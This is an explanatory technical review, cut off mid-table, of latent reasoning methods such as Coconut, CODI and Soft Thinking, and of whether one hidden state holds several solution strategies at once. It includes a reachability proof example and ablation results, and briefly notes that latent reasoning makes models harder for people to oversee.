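# Testing whether a model's hidden state holds several solution strategies at once by decoding it into text

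## Reasoning in vectors and the claim that one vector holds several strategies

Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps before they answer. A latent reasoning model instead passes vectors (long lists of numbers) from one step to the next and writes only the answer. Several research groups claim that one such vector can hold more than one strategy for solving the problem at the same time. They usually support this claim by decoding the vector into equations or answers and finding that the readings differ.

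### Hidden states, sampling and entropy

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Every token has an embedding, a vector that represents it at the model's input. The model passes the embeddings through a stack of layers, and at each position, each layer computes a new vector from the vectors at that position and earlier ones. A hidden state is the vector at a given position and layer. In GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that many of the experiments use, each hidden state has 768 numbers.

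To get the next token, the model multiplies the final layer's hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. That gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$$

After "180 + 60 =", a model may assign almost all of the next-token probability to "240". At the start of a solution, where several first steps would work, it may spread the probability over many tokens.

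The software then picks one token from this distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so the same question always produces the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and the temperature sets how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. The software divides every score by the temperature before the softmax, so values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.02 at temperature 0.1, so sampling becomes almost the same as greedy decoding.

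Shannon entropy puts the spread of a distribution into one number:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. A distribution with all its weight on one token has an entropy of 0, an even split between two tokens gives 0.69 nats, and an even split among four gives 1.39. Entropy doesn't show which tokens compete, so an even split between "add" and "multiply" gives the same value as one between "the" and "a". *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) found that when off-the-shelf models made uncertain predictions, the uncertainty seemed to be between prepositions or punctuation marks, not between the things the problem was about.

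### Three ways of leaving the word out

In written chain of thought, the model generates its reasoning steps token by token before the answer. At each step, one token is chosen from a distribution and fed back as the next input, and the alternatives do not appear in the text. Some information about them may remain, since later positions can still draw on the hidden states behind earlier tokens, but the model has to continue a text in which the choice is already made. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes this commitment as a trade-off, in which following a single path makes precise computation possible but also makes an early mistake more harmful.

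Coconut, the method that most of the later work builds on or argues with, drops the choice altogether. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, take the final layer's hidden state and feed it straight back in, at the place where the embedding of a chosen token would have gone. If the latent phase starts after position $i$, the inputs run

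$$e(x_1), \ldots, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, \ldots$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$. Each $h$ that goes back in this way is a latent state; the literature also uses "continuous thought" and "latent thought" for the same object. After a fixed number of them the model returns to ordinary text and writes the answer.

A model that has only seen token embeddings has to learn to use latent states as inputs, and Hao and colleagues teach it in stages. Training starts with fully written solutions. At stage $k$, $k \times c$ latent states replace the first $k$ written steps, with $c$ set to 2 for arithmetic and 1 for logic puzzles, so both end with six latent states. The training signal covers only the remaining text, so it rewards latent states for making the rest of the solution easier to predict. It doesn't require them to copy the steps they replaced or to hold alternatives, and if they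 do hold alternatives, that is a by-product. The stages are essential. When Hao and colleagues went directly to the last one, accuracy on grade-school arithmetic fell from 34.1% to 14.4%, slightly below that of a model trained without any reasoning steps.

CODI keeps the loop and changes the training. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, pass each hidden state through a small two-layer network before it goes back in. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) puts both methods into one formula, in which the next input is

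$$e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

and $g$ leaves the vector alone in Coconut and is a learned function in CODI. The larger difference is distillation, the practice of training a student model to match what a teacher model computes. Here one network plays both parts. As teacher it works through the written solution, and as student it gets six latent states and no written steps. Three losses train it together: one on the teacher's text, one on the student's answer, and one on the distance between the hidden states of teacher and student, at every layer, at the colon in "The answer is:". Shen and colleagues remove the last step of the teacher's solution, because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it and its hidden state would carry little of the reasoning. When they removed the distance term, the accuracy of GPT-2 fell from 43.7% to 24.5%, while removing the small network cost it barely a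 point. The match applies at one position after the latent states, so CODI too leaves open what the latent states themselves contain.

Soft Thinking needs no training at all. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, keep the whole distribution and feed in the average of all the token embeddings, each weighted by its probability:

$$\tilde{e} = \sum_k p_k \, e(k)$$

If "add" has a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "add" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "multiply". Zhang and colleagues chose this over Coconut's loop because in models above roughly 7 billion parameters, the final hidden states and the input embeddings usually occupy different spaces, so a raw hidden state makes a poor input. They tested models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. A pretrained model was not trained on such mixtures and can start repeating itself, so they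 end the latent phase once the entropy has stayed below a threshold for several steps in a row.

They offer an argument for why the mixture should carry several paths. The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a sum over every possible first token $t$, and so on for each later token. Soft Thinking replaces the sum with a single run on the average input:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t) \approx p(y \mid x, \tilde{e})$$

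The two sides agree exactly if the model's output is linear in that input. Transformers are not linear, so the derivation shows what the method approximates but not how closely. The mixtures are also closer to a single token than the formula suggests. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.18 nats in the weights for QwQ-32B, one of the models Zhang and colleagues had used. That is close to the entropy of a 96-to-4 split between two tokens, though the average covers a wide range of steps.

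Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also distinguish "forced" mixtures from "learned" ones. The mixture in Soft Thinking is forced because the method builds it into the input, and the open question is whether it persists through the model's layers. Any mixture in Coconut would have to be learned, so the first question is whether one exists at all. The same is true of CODI and of PLaT, a design from *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) that adds a separate trained network to turn latent states into text.

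Coconut and CODI do not sample while they reason, so a given question always produces the same latent states. For this reason, Shen and colleagues report a single run for each latent method, but an average of ten runs at temperature 0.1 for written reasoning. If decoding one of these states several times gives different equations, the differences come from randomness in the decoding.

### The test problems

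Almost everything in this line of work uses two kinds of problem. The first is grade-school arithmetic in words. GSM8K-Aug is a training set of about 385,000 such problems, which its makers obtained by having GPT-4 expand an older set, GSM8K. Its solutions contain equations and no prose. In one of them, a company has 600 employees, of whom 30% got a promotion and 10% a bonus, and the solver has to find how many got neither. The reference solution runs

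600 × 30/100 = 180; 600 × 10/100 = 60; 180 + 60 = 240; 600 − 240 = 360.

It assumes that nobody got both. On the same assumption, one could add the percentages first: 30 + 10 = 40, then 100 − 40 = 60, then 600 × 60/100 = 360. These count as two strategies here because they reach the same answer through different intermediate quantities. The number 60 appears in both, as a count of people in one and a percentage in the other, so someone who decoded "60" from a vector could not tell which strategy it belonged to. Such alternatives are common. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) combined the reference solutions with those from an extended version of the dataset and found between one and ten valid solutions per problem, with a median of five.

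The second kind of problem is a chain of category statements about invented creatures. Hao and colleagues built ProsQA from such problems. A small example would be: "Rex is a dax. Every dax is a wug and a zug. Every wug is a blicket. Is Rex a blicket or a gorple?" Two links lead from "dax", but only the one through "wug" reaches an answer. Real ProsQA problems average 23 names and 36 links, and the shortest route averages nearly four steps, so there are many wrong paths. PrOntoQA is older and has fewer distracting branches, and its answers are true or false. For example, a chain might end with "Max is a numpus; numpuses are not wooden", and the solver must judge whether Max is not wooden.

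### The claim and what hangs on it

The claim that one vector holds several paths goes back to an experiment on ProsQA. Hao and colleagues had Coconut compute one latent state and then continue in words, and they measured the probability of each category it might name next. In their example, a person named Alex belonged to four categories, and the most probable, "lempus", got only 0.33. After a second latent state, the most probable category was "rorpus" at 0.87, which was reachable from "grimpus", another of the four. Hao and colleagues interpreted this as a form of breadth-first search, a procedure that examines all the options at one depth before going deeper. Across the test set, the probability was also more spread out after the first latent state than after the second.

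That is suggestive, but an ordinary hidden state also yields a spread of probabilities wherever the next word is uncertain. The figures fit equally well whether the model is following four paths or has not yet computed which link is right.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026) makes the claim in general terms, noting that a latent state can in principle represent several plausible next steps at once because it never has to become one token. *MUX* (2026) goes further and presents parallel exploration of different solution paths as something latent reasoning already makes possible. The usual word for this is superposition, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues credit its popularity to a theoretical 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues on searching graphs. The word also has an older sense, used in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and still current in reviews such as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*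 (2026), in which a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. Those features need not be rival solutions.

If the claim holds, latent reasoning could follow several routes with the computation needed for one and choose between them late, once it is clear which ones fail. Written reasoning cannot easily do this. The published scores look partly favourable. With GPT-2, Coconut scored 97.0% on ProsQA, against 77.5% for written reasoning, but 34.1% on GSM8K, against 42.9%. Soft Thinking's average score across four mathematical benchmarks was up to 2.48 points higher than that of written reasoning. *SuperThoughts* (2026) observes that earlier latent methods have mostly been shown to work in simple settings and often score below written reasoning on hard benchmarks.

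The claim that one vector holds several strategies is about what a latent state contains, but the usual evaluations measure accuracy and the number of tokens, as Seddik and Fard (2026) point out in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*. Those scores are the wrong kind of evidence, because a model can become more accurate for reasons unrelated to parallel paths. More direct tests have cast doubt on the claim. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) found that models running Soft Thinking rely mostly on the single most probable token in the mixture. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which Coconut and CODI gained nothing from training on additional valid solutions to the same problems. If their vectors had room for several strategies, this training would be expected to help, although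 a model might have the room and never learn to use it.

The question also matters for oversight. People can currently learn how a model reached its answer by reading its written reasoning, which is not always faithful but has helped them catch misbehaviour. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, count this among the best safety techniques and worry that developers may give it up because vectors can store much more than text. Decoding latent states would then restore some of the lost oversight. Superposition would make that harder, because a reader who recovered only one of the two strategies in a state would have a correct but incomplete account and no sign that anything was missing.

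## What would count as several strategies in one state

The claim that a vector holds two strategies can mean at least three things, and people can easily mistake evidence of the weakest for evidence of the strongest. The company problem from the previous section shows the difference. One strategy reaches the answer, 360, by way of 180 and 240 employees, and the other by way of 40% and the remaining 60%. Suppose a model has computed one latent state on its way to the answer, and researchers want to know whether that state contains both strategies.

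### Readout, content and use

The weakest version of the claim, the *readout version*, is that a decoder given the state writes valid texts that follow different strategies. It is true if twelve of twenty sampled readouts go through 180 and eight go through 40, and false if every valid readout follows the same strategy. But the result depends on the decoder as well as the state, and a decoder that has learned many ways of solving such problems could produce the variety itself.

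The *content version* places the strategies in the state. It holds that the state identifies particular candidates, beyond what a decoder could work out from the question alone. That comparison needs some care. Because Coconut and CODI do not sample while they reason, the question $Q$ fully determines the state $S$ for a given model. It follows that

$$I(S; Z \mid Q) = 0$$

for anything else $Z$ that one might want to know, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In other words, someone with the question, the model and unlimited computing power learns nothing more from the state. The state can still save work. A small decoder might be unable to solve the company problem but able to find 180 and 40 in a state where the model has already computed them. The content version is therefore about what a decoder of limited ability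 can extract, and a fair test also gives the same kind of decoder the question without the state. The content version also predicts which strategies should appear. If a problem has five valid solutions and the state holds two of them, the readouts should favour those two.

The *use version* also requires the model's later computation to use each candidate. If a state contains 180 and 40, for example, the model would continue working from both, or compare them and drop one. Researchers could test this by removing one candidate from the state. The later computation that depends on that candidate should then disappear, while the computation that depends on the other should remain. Latent reasoning can provide the hoped-for efficiency only if this version holds, because storing a second strategy doesn't help a model that then ignores it.

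If a model uses several candidates from a state, the state must contain them, and a good enough decoder could read them out. But a decoder may also read out candidates that the model doesn't use. In the ProsQA experiment by Hao and colleagues, Coconut spread its probability over several categories after one latent state, which is evidence about what the state contains. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that Coconut's ability to produce such mixtures is unsurprising, because until its final training stage it trains on solutions that start with latent states and continue in words. They add that the experiment doesn't show that Coconut needs the apparent tree search to solve the problem.

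### How Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define superposition

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define a model as reasoning in superposition at position $i$ if its hidden state $h_i^{(\ell)}$ at layer $\ell$ "encodes in token space a distribution over multiple candidate continuations". They read this distribution by vocabulary projection, which applies the model's output matrix and then the softmax to a hidden state from any layer.

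Superposition is *forced* if someone builds it into the input as a weighted average of token embeddings, as Soft Thinking does. It is *learned* if it emerges from training a model to use latent states on a task that rewards exploring several paths in parallel.

The basic definition covers the content version, but only for single tokens. Vocabulary projection is one matrix multiplication and can't solve a word problem, so if 180 and 40 both score highly, the model has probably computed both. The definition doesn't require the model to use these candidates afterwards. The condition for learned superposition makes it more likely that the model uses them, since the task rewards doing so, but doesn't establish it.

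The definition also covers a state whose only uncertainty is about punctuation. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues recognize this problem and write that meaningful parallel exploration probably requires a superposition of whole strategies.

### Other reasons why readouts differ

Readouts can differ just because the model's next step is undetermined. Suppose the model gives "180" a probability of 0.6 as the next number and "40" a probability of 0.4. Sampling will then produce both kinds of solution, and the rest of each readout will follow from whichever number was sampled. The state contains one open choice, and the model may not have computed anything beyond it. Testing this would require looking for quantities from later steps. If the model is carrying out both strategies, its later states should contain both 240 and the remaining 60%.

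Some readouts may also differ only in wording. "600 × 30/100 = 180", "600 × 0.3 = 180" and "30% of 600 is 180" count as three branches because their text differs, but they all use the same strategy. Converting readouts into their intermediate quantities before comparing them removes most of these duplicates. This works less well when a readout leaves out a step, because "600 − 240 = 360" doesn't show how the model got 240.

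It is harder to rule out that the state stores only the facts of the problem (600 employees, 30%, 10%, how many got neither). A decoder that can do arithmetic could compute either solution from these facts, even if the model had computed nothing. The state probably does contain these facts. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that transformer language models map different input texts to different hidden states. Billions of tests on six models found no two texts that shared a state, and the paper's algorithm, SIPIT, reconstructs the exact input from hidden activations.

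Coconut's first latent state is a vector of this kind, because it is the final layer's hidden state at the end of the question. In principle, it therefore determines the whole question. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the main result concerns the state at the last position and that the proof idealises the finite-precision numbers real models use. It also mentions earlier work that trained models to recover the input text from a language model's output probabilities, often successfully, so the worry isn't only theoretical. If a state stores the question and the decoder can solve it, we would expect several correct and different readouts.

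### A transformer that provably uses every candidate

The best theoretical case for the use version comes from *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which studies reachability in directed graphs. A directed graph is a set of nodes joined by one-way links. The model receives a list of links, a starting node and two candidate destinations, and has to name which destination can be reached from the start. ProsQA is the same task in words.

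They prove that a two-layer transformer can solve this task with $D$ latent states, where $D$ is the graph's diameter, the largest number of links on a shortest path between two connected nodes. One set of parameters works for every graph up to a chosen size. The key lemma gives the exact content of the latent state after $c$ steps:

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

Here $V_c$ is the set of nodes within $c$ links of the start, $|V_c|$ is the number of nodes in it, and $u_v$ is the embedding of node $v$. Dividing by the square root keeps the vector's length at 1. The state contains every node reached so far, including the search frontier, which is the set of nodes exactly $c$ links from the start.

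The transformer computes each new state from the last one in three operations:

1. Each link appears in the input as a source node, a target node and a marker. In the first layer, attention (the operation that moves information between positions) copies the source and the target into separate parts of the marker's vector.
2. In the second layer, the model takes the dot product of the current state with every stored source, multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The product is positive if the state contains the source and zero if it doesn't, so almost all the attention goes to links that lead out of reached nodes. The model adds the targets of these links to the state.
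3. A small network sets every weight below a threshold to zero and all the others to the same value. This removes noise and evens out the weights.

To answer, the model adds both candidates to the last state. That state already contains the reachable candidate, which therefore ends up with twice the weight of the other.

The best result that Zhu and colleagues could cite for written reasoning by a transformer with a fixed number of layers was $O(n^2)$ steps for a graph with $n$ nodes, which means the number of steps grows at most in proportion to $n^2$. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reaches the same bound in an abstract model of language models. A ProsQA graph has about 23 nodes, so $n^2$ is about 530, while a typical solution has only three or four links. But the quadratic figure is an upper bound, and Zhu and colleagues leave a proof that written reasoning can't do better to future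 work.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) shows that $O(|E| \log |V|)$ written steps are enough to solve the problem on graphs without cycles, which include those in ProsQA. Here $|E|$ is the number of links and $|V|$ the number of nodes. With 36 links and 23 nodes, that is about 160 steps, ignoring constant factors. The paper also proves a lower bound, but only for transformers with hard attention, an idealised kind in which each attention head attends only to the best match. Latent states still seem likely to have an advantage, and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) argues more generally that they allow more efficient parallel computation.

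The theorem also assumes that each node has its own token, exactly one candidate is reachable, and the input has a maximum length. The small network uses a sharp threshold where ordinary models use smooth functions. Most importantly, the token embeddings are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, so each can be recovered from their sum. This requires at least as many dimensions as tokens, and the construction reserves three blocks of that size. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the blocks could share a smaller space if the directions were almost at right angles. GPT-2 Small would need this because it has about 50,000 tokens and only 768 dimensions.

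### A five-node example

Take five nodes, A to E, with the links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D and E→D. The start is A and the candidates are D and E. D is reachable, while E has a link going out but none coming in. Let the embeddings be

$$u_A = (1,0,0,0,0), \quad u_B = (0,1,0,0,0), \quad \ldots, \quad u_E = (0,0,0,0,1)$$

The dot product of a state with a node's embedding is then just the state's entry for that node.

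| State | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t_0$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $t_0$ after attention | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| $t_1$ | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| $t_1$ after attention | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0 |
| $t_2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

At the start, only the links out of A have a source with a positive dot product. Attention splits evenly between them, and a scaling factor of $1/\sqrt{3}$ from the first layer turns each half into 0.29. The threshold is $1/(4n)$, or 0.05 for five nodes. A, B and C exceed it, so the network gives them equal weight, and the first latent state is

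$$t_1 = \frac{u_A + u_B + u_C}{\sqrt{3}}$$

In the second step, A, B and C all have a dot product of 0.58 with the state, while D and E have 0. Four links now match, and each adds 0.14 to its target. B and C both lead to D, so D receives two shares. The link E→D contributes nothing, because E isn't in the state. The model has expanded both frontier nodes, B and C, in one step, whereas a written solution would have had to name one of them and follow it. When the model adds the two candidates at the end, D has a weight of 2 and E a weight of 1 before the final scaling, so the answer is D.

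This transformer meets the condition for use. If someone erased B and C from $t_1$, the next step would only reach B and C again, so $t_2$ would lack D and nothing would distinguish D from E. Erasing C alone would leave the answer unchanged, because the model would still reach D through B. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model didn't use the erased candidate.

The example also shows a limit of the theorem. Without the link C→D, $t_2$ would be the same, because the vector records which nodes the search has reached but not the routes it took, although the list of links and the earlier states are still available elsewhere. Strategies in arithmetic are more like routes. A sum of the embeddings for 40, 60, 180 and 240 would contain the intermediate numbers of both solutions to the company problem, but not which numbers belong to the same solution. The theorem establishes the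 use version for nodes, but a state that held whole strategies would also need to encode which steps belong together.

### From the proof to trained models

Zhu and colleagues prove that suitable parameters exist by constructing them by hand. Training can settle on any parameters that make the right output likely, and there are other ways to solve reachability. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers with enough layers can solve it without any reasoning steps. A model with $d$ layers can handle graphs of up to $2^{(d-20)/2}$ nodes, so 30 layers suffice for a graph with 23 nodes. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) gives a construction for looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly. The construction keeps a table of which nodes connect to which and joins known paths end to end, so the length of path it covers grows exponentially with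 the number of loops. A model could also exploit some regularity in the dataset. Any of these methods could produce high accuracy, so finding out which one a trained model uses requires examining its internal computation.

Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model of width 768 from scratch on ProsQA problems that need three or four steps. At stage $i$, the model learned to predict the $i$-th node of the reference path after $i$ latent states. It reached near-perfect accuracy. With written reasoning, a model of the same size solved about 75% of the problems and a twelve-layer model solved 83%, where guessing gives 50%. But the written solutions contained only the correct path. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* reports perfect accuracy on random acyclic graphs with 5 to 35 nodes for transformers trained on longer chains, of length $O(|E| \log |V|)$.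 The data and models differ, but part of the gap between latent and written reasoning may come from what the written solutions left out.

Zhu and colleagues took the dot products of the latent states with the node embeddings to see what the states contained. The table gives the averages over three training runs. The frontier nodes are a subset of the reachable nodes, and the optimal nodes, which lie on the reference path, are a subset of the frontier nodes.

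| Nodes | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reachable | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| Reachable | 3.64 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Frontier | 5.20 | 2.59 | 2.02 | 2.23 |
| Optimal | 6.59 | 4.85 | 5.96 | 9.35 |

At the first step, values are high across the frontier, much as in the lemma. By the fourth step, the optimal nodes score about four times the frontier average, which includes them. If a frontier had six nodes and one was optimal, the other five would average only about 0.8. The trained states therefore give the right path far more weight than it would get under the proof's equal weights.

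Zhu and colleagues trained another model with a random frontier node as the target at each stage. It reached similar accuracy with a similar pattern of dot products, so this preference isn't simply a result of always training on the right path.

The dot products alone could also mean that the model has one undecided choice. The model is trained to predict the next node from each state, so when it can't yet tell which neighbour is right, it should give several of them high scores. The attention scores come closer to showing that the model uses several nodes at once. At the first step, links out of reached nodes received an average score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for the rest, so the model was collecting the targets of several links at once. By the fourth step, the averages were 0.29 and 0.12, with standard deviations larger than the difference, while links on the reference path received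 2.23. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether erasing individual nodes from a state made their successors disappear.

It was also unclear why training on one path per problem should produce a state with several. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, analyse this in a simplified model. They follow a single number, $\mu$, which measures how strongly the current state attends to links whose source it contains. If $\lambda_u$ is the weight of node $u$ in the current state, the weight of node $v$ in the next one is

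$$\beta_v = \lambda_v + \mu \sum_{u \to v} \lambda_u$$

where the sum runs over the nodes with a link to $v$. In the five-node example, D gains twice as much as a node with a single incoming link would. A very large $\mu$ would therefore concentrate the probability on well-connected nodes, whether or not they lead to the answer. With $\mu$ at zero, the model would ignore the links altogether.

During training, $\mu$ changes at a rate proportional to

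$$d_\star - F(\mu)$$

Here $d_\star$ is the number of links from reached nodes into the next node of the reference path, and $F(\mu)$ is the average of the same number over all nodes, weighted by the probability the model gives each node. As $\mu$ grows, the model gives more probability to well-connected nodes, so $F(\mu)$ rises until it equals $d_\star$ and $\mu$ stops growing. If the reference node isn't the best-connected one, $\mu$ stops at a finite value, and the other plausible nodes keep a share of the probability. A training objective that rewards every reachable node makes $\mu$ grow without limit, because there is no single reference node to stop the growth.

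The analysis explains how a superposition can spread from one step to the next, assuming that the first layer copies the links correctly, attention is linear, and the current state is an even mixture of the reached nodes. In a real two-layer model that reached 96.2% accuracy, the difference in attention scores between frontier links and other links rose and then levelled off at around 60, as the theory predicts. A difference that large sends nearly all the attention to frontier links, but it doesn't show how evenly the attention is divided among them. The pattern also appeared in the third and fourth latent states when the model had trained with only two.

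All these experiments used small models trained from scratch, with a separate token for each node. Hao and colleagues had instead started from a pretrained GPT-2. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared the two approaches and found signs of superposition only in the models trained from scratch.

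## Checking first that the model uses its latent states

A decoder can turn a latent state into a correct equation even if the model's answer doesn't depend on that state. Suppose a model works out the answer to the company problem, 360, while it reads the question. Its latent states might still contain 180 and 40, but the model wouldn't have used those states to reach 360. Before decoding any latent states, researchers therefore need to check whether the answer depends on them. They can do this without a decoder by shortening the latent phase, removing it or replacing its states, and seeing whether the answer changes.

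### Ending the latent phase early

Coconut and CODI normally compute six latent states, and then a special token ends the latent phase. Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted this token after 0 to 5 states to force an early answer, and compared each early answer with the answer after all six. The *first match* is the smallest number of latent states that gives the same answer as all six. The *stable match* is the smallest number from which the answer no longer changes.

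In an example from Dilgren and Wiegreffe, a man fetches 5 pails of water in the morning and 6 in the afternoon, and each pail holds 5 litres. The model answers 85 with no latent states or one, 55 with two, 165 with three, and 55 again with four, five or six. The first match is at two states and the stable match is at four. Both measures use the model's own answer with all six states as the reference, so they can also be low on a problem that it always gets wrong.

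They tested GPT-2 Small and Meta's newer Llama 3.2 1B. As a baseline, they fine-tuned the same models to write out their reasoning, then removed whole steps from it. The table gives the average percentage of latent states or written steps that a model needed, for the first match before the slash and for the stable match after it.

| Base model | Dataset | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
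| GPT-2 Small | GSM8K-Aug | 98.1 / 99.3 | 54.4 / 69.0 | 44.2 / 53.6 |
| GPT-2 Small | ProsQA | 92.0 / 97.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 2.5 / 4.0 |
| GPT-2 Small | PrOntoQA | 45.5 / 47.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.3 / 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K-Aug | 89.3 / 90.6 | 19.5 / 22.5 | 30.9 / 37.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | ProsQA | 71.1 / 74.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | PrOntoQA | 54.6 / 54.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.7 |

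On the two logic datasets, the latent models almost always gave their final answer with no latent states. On arithmetic they needed some, though fewer than the six available. Coconut with GPT-2 reached its final answer after about four on average, and Coconut with Llama after little more than one. The number varied greatly between arithmetic problems, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points.

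The model's confidence could change even when its answer doesn't, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tracked the probability of the final answer. On the logic datasets, this probability stayed near 1 however many latent states the model had, while on arithmetic it rose as the model computed more of them.

Early stopping also gives the model an input of unfamiliar length, so a wrong answer might come from that and not from the loss of what the states contained. To avoid this problem, Dilgren and Wiegreffe averaged the latent states at each position over the validation problems and used these averages in every test problem. The model still received six vectors, but they contained nothing specific to the question. Arithmetic accuracy fell by 26.0 points for Coconut with GPT-2, 31.5 for CODI with GPT-2 and 25.0 for CODI with Llama. Coconut with Llama lost only 5.8 points, which fits its early stable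 match. On the logic datasets, no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points.

Removing a latent state also tends to change more answers in arithmetic than in commonsense questions. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one latent state at a time to zero and counted how many answers changed. The share reached 10 to 20% or more for several models on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, but mostly stayed below 10% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Stronger base models changed their answers less often on both datasets, so a result for GPT-2 may not carry over to a larger model.

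### Removing the latent states altogether

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed all the latent states from models fine-tuned with Coconut on ProsQA and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two possible answers. They tested GPT-2 and three models from SmolLM2, a family of small open models, on 300 validation problems.

| Fine-tuned model | With latent states (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|
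| GPT-2, 124M parameters | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2, 135M | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2, 360M | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The largest drop, one point, amounts to three problems. A few problems may still depend on latent states. On the 500-problem test set, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found 17 problems that their Coconut model answered correctly only with latent states.

Models trained from scratch behaved very differently. These used a simplified version of ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens, and training followed the scheme of Zhu and colleagues. A two-layer model fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also report averages over three training runs, which make the effect of depth look quite different:

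| Layers | Main result, with / without (%) | Average of three runs, with / without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5 / 13.8 | 96.0 / 30.9 |
| 4 | 96.2 / 16.0 | 96.9 / 33.2 |
| 8 | 95.2 / 53.0 | 83.4 / 67.9 |
| 12 | 91.2 / 34.1 | 71.7 / 54.4 |

In the main results, removing the latent states greatly lowers the score at every depth. But the average gap between scores with and without them is about 65 points for two and four layers and only 15 to 17 for eight and twelve. Results also vary between runs. One four-layer model scored 61.8% without latent states, and at twelve layers the standard deviation of the gap was larger than the average gap. The evidence that models need their latent states is therefore strong for two layers and weak for twelve.

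The two-layer figure of 13.8% is below the roughly 50% that guessing between the two candidates would give, which suggests that removing the latent states does more than take information away. In this training scheme, the number of latent states also indicates which node on the path to name. A model with no latent states may name a node near the start, which would count as wrong even if it could have picked the right candidate. Replacing the latent states with average ones would keep their number constant and show how much of the drop remains.

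Width mattered more than depth. Latent states helped little in two-layer models of width 64, which scored 64.9% with them and 62.3% without. The scores were 75.4% and 27.2% at width 256, and 96.7% and 32.0% at width 768. This fits the general idea behind the proof by Zhu and colleagues. Their construction would need 120 dimensions for 40 tokens, but trained two-layer models of width 128 still gained only 6.5 points from latent states. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues made the models deeper and narrower, keeping the number of parameters at about 15 million, the gain from latent states shrank to 2.4 points at twelve layers.

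### One model with three ways of answering

If a fine-tuned model doesn't need latent states on ProsQA, something else must explain its high score. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's replication, Coconut with GPT-2 scored 98.0%, while a GPT-2 fine-tuned to answer directly scored 76.0%. But Coconut, unlike the direct-answer model, had also trained on written solutions, and it had made twice as many passes over the data.

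To separate training from latent steps, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a method from Cywinski and colleagues and trained single models to answer in three modes. For Coconut, the training loss is the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{written}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{direct}}$$

with equal weights, and the CODI version adds its usual distillation term. Special tokens after the question tell the model whether to use latent states, write out its steps or answer at once. All three modes share the same parameters and training data, so a difference in accuracy between them reflects what the model does after reading the question. The table gives accuracy in the order direct, written, latent.

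| Training method and base model | GSM8K-Aug (%) | ProsQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 Small | 22.4 / 41.3 / 22.1 | 94.2 / 88.2 / 94.2 |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 29.2 / 59.4 / 30.1 | 99.8 / 98.4 / 99.8 |
| CODI, GPT-2 Small | 27.8 / 37.2 / 33.7 | 79.8 / 72.6 / 80.0 |
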